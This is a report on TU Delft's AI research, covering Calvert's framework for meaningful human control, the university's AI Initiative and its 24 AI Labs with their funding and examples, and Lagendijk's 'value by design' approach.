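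Calvert sets out nine principles, drawn from work on weapons, cars and healthcare, and a diagram with three levels. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, user training and the immediate surroundings are on the next level, and government, regulators and society are on the outermost. Control can improve through experience at the centre or through deliberate changes from outside, such as a software update or a new training course. One principle, redundancy, is new to the theory. It says that a safety-critical system needs a backup for when control fails. In Calvert's medical example, a diagnostic system alerts the doctor when its confidence is low, which is close to what Lagendijk had called for in his lecture.

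The reply is only partly convincing. Calvert built the framework from existing literature and has not tried it on a real system. He concedes that each field must fill in the details and that the tracking condition is harder to capture than tracing. His earlier work with colleagues on automated driving is more concrete, and includes a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert over a car. AiTech had wanted its projects to produce this kind of number.

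Kuilman's Delft doctoral thesis, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), examines how technology influences the people who are supposed to control it. Once a technology is widely used, institutions and policies grow up around it and people get used to the standard it sets, so it becomes hard to change or abandon. Kuilman gives the example of how much would have to change for people to live without cars. This influence complicates the tracking condition, because some of the human reasons that a system tracks may be products of the technology itself. Jonker and Cavalcante Siebert, who co-wrote the joint paper, supervised the thesis with Buijsman, from the university's ethics and philosophy of technology group.

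## The TU Delft AI Initiative and the AI Labs

In 2020, while AiTech was still running, TU Delft launched the TU Delft AI Initiative, a much larger programme with a broader aim. It was meant to bring AI into the research and teaching of all eight faculties and to give outside partners a single point of contact.

Much of the work the Initiative coordinates already existed. TU Delft counted 700 academics doing fundamental research on AI and a fast-growing group of about the same size using AI in other fields. In its self-assessment of computer science for 2015–2020, TU Delft describes an earlier collaboration, Delft Data Science, as the Initiative's precursor and sets the goal of adding AI and data to the curriculum of virtually every student. TU Delft also planned a joint education programme, which could reach 85,000 students, with Erasmus University Rotterdam, Leiden University and two university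 medical centres.

### Seventy million euros and six million

In June 2020 the university said it planned to double its annual budget for AI, data and digitalisation to 70 million euros, which implies it was already spending about 35 million, according to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *TU Delft launches first eight TU Delft AI Labs* (2020). The extra money was meant for recruiting researchers, setting up research units, developing courses and strengthening partnerships. The university did not say in its two later announcements of new labs whether spending was on course to reach this goal.

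The labs presumably account for a small part of that sum. TU Delft made more than 6 million euros a year available for the 24 labs, or roughly 250,000 euros per lab. Together they received about six times as much per year as AiTech.

### How a lab works

The labs are built on TU Delft's distinction between research in AI, which improves AI methods, and research with AI, which uses them to answer questions in another field. Geert-Jan Houben, the computer scientist who leads the Initiative, explained the reason for combining the two in *Houben*, an early 2021 interview in Delta. If AI researchers and water engineers design a system together, the engineers get a tool they can use now. The AI researchers may discover that their method is too slow or laborious for a real problem, and then go back to improve it.

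Each lab therefore has two directors, normally one from each side, and four PhD students. According to the self-assessment, the directors are assistant professors, a junior rank, and most are on the tenure track, a trial period that can lead to a permanent post. The PhD students have contracts of five years instead of the usual four. The extra year is for teaching, which takes up about a fifth of their time, because the university also wanted the labs to increase its capacity to teach AI.

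Houben expected the labs to change how engineers design things. An engineer traditionally builds a prototype, tests it and revises the design if necessary. With AI that has learned from data, the engineer can often simulate the design instead, which may be faster and cheaper. A simulation can also show future users what a building would be like before construction. Houben's main worry was reliability. Someone has to check that the examples used to train the system leave nothing out, and he wanted the labs to find out when simulation works and when it doesn't.

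### Three rounds of eight

TU Delft launched the first eight labs on 2 June 2020. Their subjects included new materials, 3D models of cities and medical applications. One of them, the CiTyAI-Lab, planned to use street images and Twitter feeds to study qualities of city life that ordinary statistics don't capture, such as attractiveness and liveability.

The second eight labs followed in early 2021, according to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *TU Delft launches new series of TU Delft AI Labs* (2021). They covered subjects such as fluid mechanics, energy systems and automated driving. The university had planned to set up all 24 labs by the end of 2021, but the last eight were due to start in March 2022. Their subjects included drones modelled on animal bodies and brains, and low-power chips that could detect epilepsy early. By then the university expected around 150 academics to be working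 in the labs, which roughly matches two directors and four PhD students per lab.

Only six of the first 16 labs had computer scientists on their teams. In the other ten, the AI expertise must have come from elsewhere in the university, which suggests that AI research in Delft had already spread well beyond the computer science departments.

TU Delft has given two figures for new academic staff. Its July 2020 job advertisement, *PhD Positions in Designing Intelligence*, promised places for 48 tenure-trackers and 96 PhD students. Its page *AI labs & talent recruitment* also lists 96 PhD students but only 24 new faculty members. Perhaps 48 counts everyone who runs a lab and 24 counts only the newcomers, since that page also allows young academics already at the university to fill the posts. However, the rector, Tim van der Hagen, said in December 2020 that TU Delft had already recruited 16 tenure-trackers,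 according to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *TU Delft appoints ‘Pro Vice-Rector’ of AI, Data and Digitalisation*. Eight labs were running by then, so this was two recruits per lab, which fits the higher figure. The university announced vacancies only for PhD students when it launched the later rounds, so the final number of newcomers is uncertain.

### Water networks and rescue teams

AidroLab is a good example of research with AI. Climate change and population growth are straining urban water systems, and managers need fast, accurate models to supply enough drinking water while limiting the risk of floods. According to Mondai's *Aidro Lab*, the lab considers graph neural networks the most promising technique.

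A graph here is a set of points joined by links. A water network has this form, with junctions and tanks as the points and pipes as the links. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its estimate for each point, such as the water pressure there, using the estimates for neighbouring points. A change in one place can therefore affect predictions further along the pipes, much as it would in the real system. The lab also wants to build a digital twin, a computer model of a city's water system on which managers could try out decisions. Houben's worry about missing examples applies here, because the most important flood to predict may be unlike any in the training data.

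The AI*MAN lab studies teamwork between people and AI. TU Delft announced in June 2020 that Anahita Jamshidnejad, from aerospace engineering, and Myrthe Tielman, from computer science, would lead it. They set out to develop AI team members that understand people, are understandable to them, and still make the best possible decisions.

Mondai describes one of the lab's examples, a search-and-rescue team in which human rescuers and autonomous drones map an unknown area, locate victims and divide the work. Another example is a social robot that helps people with autism or dementia and can explain itself to them. Tielman says the method combines control theory, which is good at making optimal decisions as conditions change, with knowledge-based AI, which is good at representing the context. A drone might need control theory to choose an efficient route and knowledge-based AI to take account of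 the rescuers' goals.

Of the two labs, this one is closer to AiTech's subject. A rescue team in which each side misjudges the other would lack the compatible pictures of the situation that AiTech's joint paper requires. Tielman also belonged to the same research group as Catholijn Jonker and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, who co-wrote the paper. Tielman has continued to work on the subject and co-supervised Verhagen's doctoral thesis from the group, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026).

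### Leadership and the end of the first five years

Lagendijk did not head the Initiative. TU Delft credits John Schmitz, dean of the faculty of electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science, with helping to drive the expansion of AI research. Schmitz liked that the labs combined fundamental questions with applications, and he expected major advances, especially in medicine.

Houben has led the Initiative since 1 December 2020 as Pro Vice Rector for AI, data and digitalisation. He acts on the rector's behalf but is not a member of the Executive Board. When he started, the job took two days a week, and he described it mainly as finding out what people were doing and putting them in touch with one another. Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven had done similar work on their tour of the campus before AiTech, though Houben had a university-wide mandate.

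Houben probably still holds the post. In September 2026 his research group's TU Delft website still listed him as Pro Vice Rector, although the page is undated and may be old. The rector he acts for has changed, since Hester Bijl was due to take over on 15 January 2026 (Leiden University, 2025).

The future of the labs is less secure. The first eight finished their five years in mid-2025 and the second eight in early 2026, while the last eight have until about March 2027. In 2021 the university promised to use the same yearly investment to start a new series of 24 labs when these ended. It does not appear to have announced one, and its finances have become much worse. TU Delft ended 2024 with a shortfall of tens of millions of euros and expected another of 25 million in 2025, according to Delta (2025). The Executive Board has asked every faculty to cut costs by about 10 per cent by 2028.

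According to Delta's review of the faculties' plans, these cuts include PhD positions funded by the AI Labs & Talent Programme at Schmitz's former faculty, though Delta could not establish how many. Current students can finish their research but will not be replaced. A second series of labs on the original scale therefore looks unlikely for now. Individual labs may still continue, because the university had hoped from the beginning that their directors would attract outside funding. Tielman also lists her lab as running from 2020 with no end date.

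### Lagendijk's two themes

Some of Lagendijk's links to the Initiative are indirect. TU Delft's *Delft Institutes* lists AiTech among 14 AI labs, institutes and initiatives, alongside the Robotics Institute and a start-up programme. The university therefore counted AiTech as part of its AI research, but the list is not evidence that the Initiative ran it. Houben and Lagendijk also worked together on AiTech's joint paper, which both signed, but this does not show that either held a post in the other's programme.

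The self-assessment provides much stronger evidence, listing Lagendijk twice among its examples of computer scientists with "pivotal and leading roles" in the Initiative. He led the theme "AI for Peace, Justice and Security", and with Houben, Jonker and Alessandro Bozzon he led "Human-Centered AI Systems". His CV omits both roles, so the lack of any mention there is not evidence that he had no part in the Initiative. He may not have considered leading a theme a formal position.

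The computer science departments wrote the self-assessment to present their own work, so they had a reason to describe their staff's roles generously. It gives no dates, budget or duties for the themes. But the departments are unlikely to have got the names wrong, because they wrote it in about 2021, when the Initiative was new and its head, Houben, was one of their professors. The evidence supports calling Lagendijk a theme leader in the Initiative but doesn't show how much work that involved.

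The self-assessment does not mention Lagendijk in its account of the AI labs. Its list of university institutes in which computer scientists play a major role omits both him and AiTech, even though a computer scientist directed AiTech.

Peace, justice and security was also one of five applications proposed by a group of companies and universities in the province of Zuid-Holland, which was preparing a joint bid to the National Growth Fund, a government investment fund. The Netherlands AI Coalition paid for the preparations. Lagendijk was on the coalition's strategy team, so he was well placed to connect the Delft research with the national funding. Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *AI for Peace, Justice and Security in Leiden, Delft and Rotterdam* begins with a project on digital threats, led by Michel van Eeten and Bram Klievink and carried out with the Dutch intelligence service AIVD.

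### Value by design

Lagendijk explained his approach to the theme in a joint interview with van Eeten, a professor of cybersecurity governance. The interview, *Smart systems provide support and also protect against prejudices*, is one of seven articles in TU Delft's *with AI and into AI* on the university's research themes.

It starts from the observation that designers are used to building systems for efficiency. A company can use AI to screen thousands of job applicants quickly, but the algorithm may favour men or white applicants. A government can use risk profiling software to pick out people for closer checks without considering how this may harm the public. Such systems must also meet legal, ethical and social requirements, including integrity and human control.

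Lagendijk says that preferences and prejudices are part of society, and he wants AI to do more than avoid adding to them. He says the Delft research aims for systems that "protect us against that" while supporting rights and security. He studies the design process, asking how to develop AI that improves the larger system it belongs to. In hiring, for example, that system would include the employer's choice of criteria and the people who make the final decision, so a fair scoring algorithm would not be enough if the rest of the process were unfair.

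His answer is value by design, in which he includes justice, security and human control by design. Human control, AiTech's subject, is one value among several here. He says researchers are discovering "slowly but surely" how to design for these values.

The interview describes no system that has protected anyone from prejudice, and van Eeten's comments help explain why one is hard to build. His example is software that searches records of computer activity for anything suspicious. At many organisations, this software follows if/then rules that people wrote, and people assess whatever it flags. AI could learn those rules and find new ones that humans can't see, but van Eeten warns that this is "just the technology". Many smart systems have not done what their users thought they did, which creates a false sense of security.

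Van Eeten blames a gap in knowledge on both sides. Experts on organisations often do not realise which values and rules of behaviour they rely on, so they cannot tell engineers what to build in. Engineers underestimate how complicated organisations are. He proposes listening first and modelling afterwards, and finding out what users need instead of what they literally ask for. Value by design depends on this step, because a designer cannot build in a value that nobody has stated. The Delft researchers work with Leiden and Erasmus universities on ethics and social questions, and with the city of The Hague and several ministries to get real-life data.

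Both professors worked on relatively small projects and hoped that the National Growth Fund would pay for large partnerships with the organisations that introduce and use AI. According to the interview, the government's funding for AI came to 300 million euros. Van Eeten argued that the research had to grow because AI can affect security and justice on a large scale, and pointed out that statistics had taken about a century to overcome its worst problems with bias and false conclusions. Lagendijk wanted to show governments and businesses that taking society's values into account is achievable as well as necessary. He had given AiTech much the same task in 2018.

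The Initiative generally describes its purpose in terms of the benefits AI can bring to society, such as better flood forecasts or earlier diagnoses. The university launched the labs to "accelerate scientific progress" and help solve social problems, and Houben spoke of achieving a greater scientific and social impact. More recently, Mondai's *The power of AI at TU Delft* has added economic progress to the aims. Lagendijk is more concerned with how a system treats people as it operates. A risk-profiling system could catch more fraud, as its builders wanted, and still treat innocent people unfairly.

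The two approaches are compatible, and several labs work on questions close to Lagendijk's. One develops fair and interpretable methods for analysing public policy, and another studies how AI can help citizens deliberate. But these labs chose such questions as their research subjects, whereas AiTech required every project to define human control for its own application. The university's announcements of the 24 labs include no comparable requirement for all of them.
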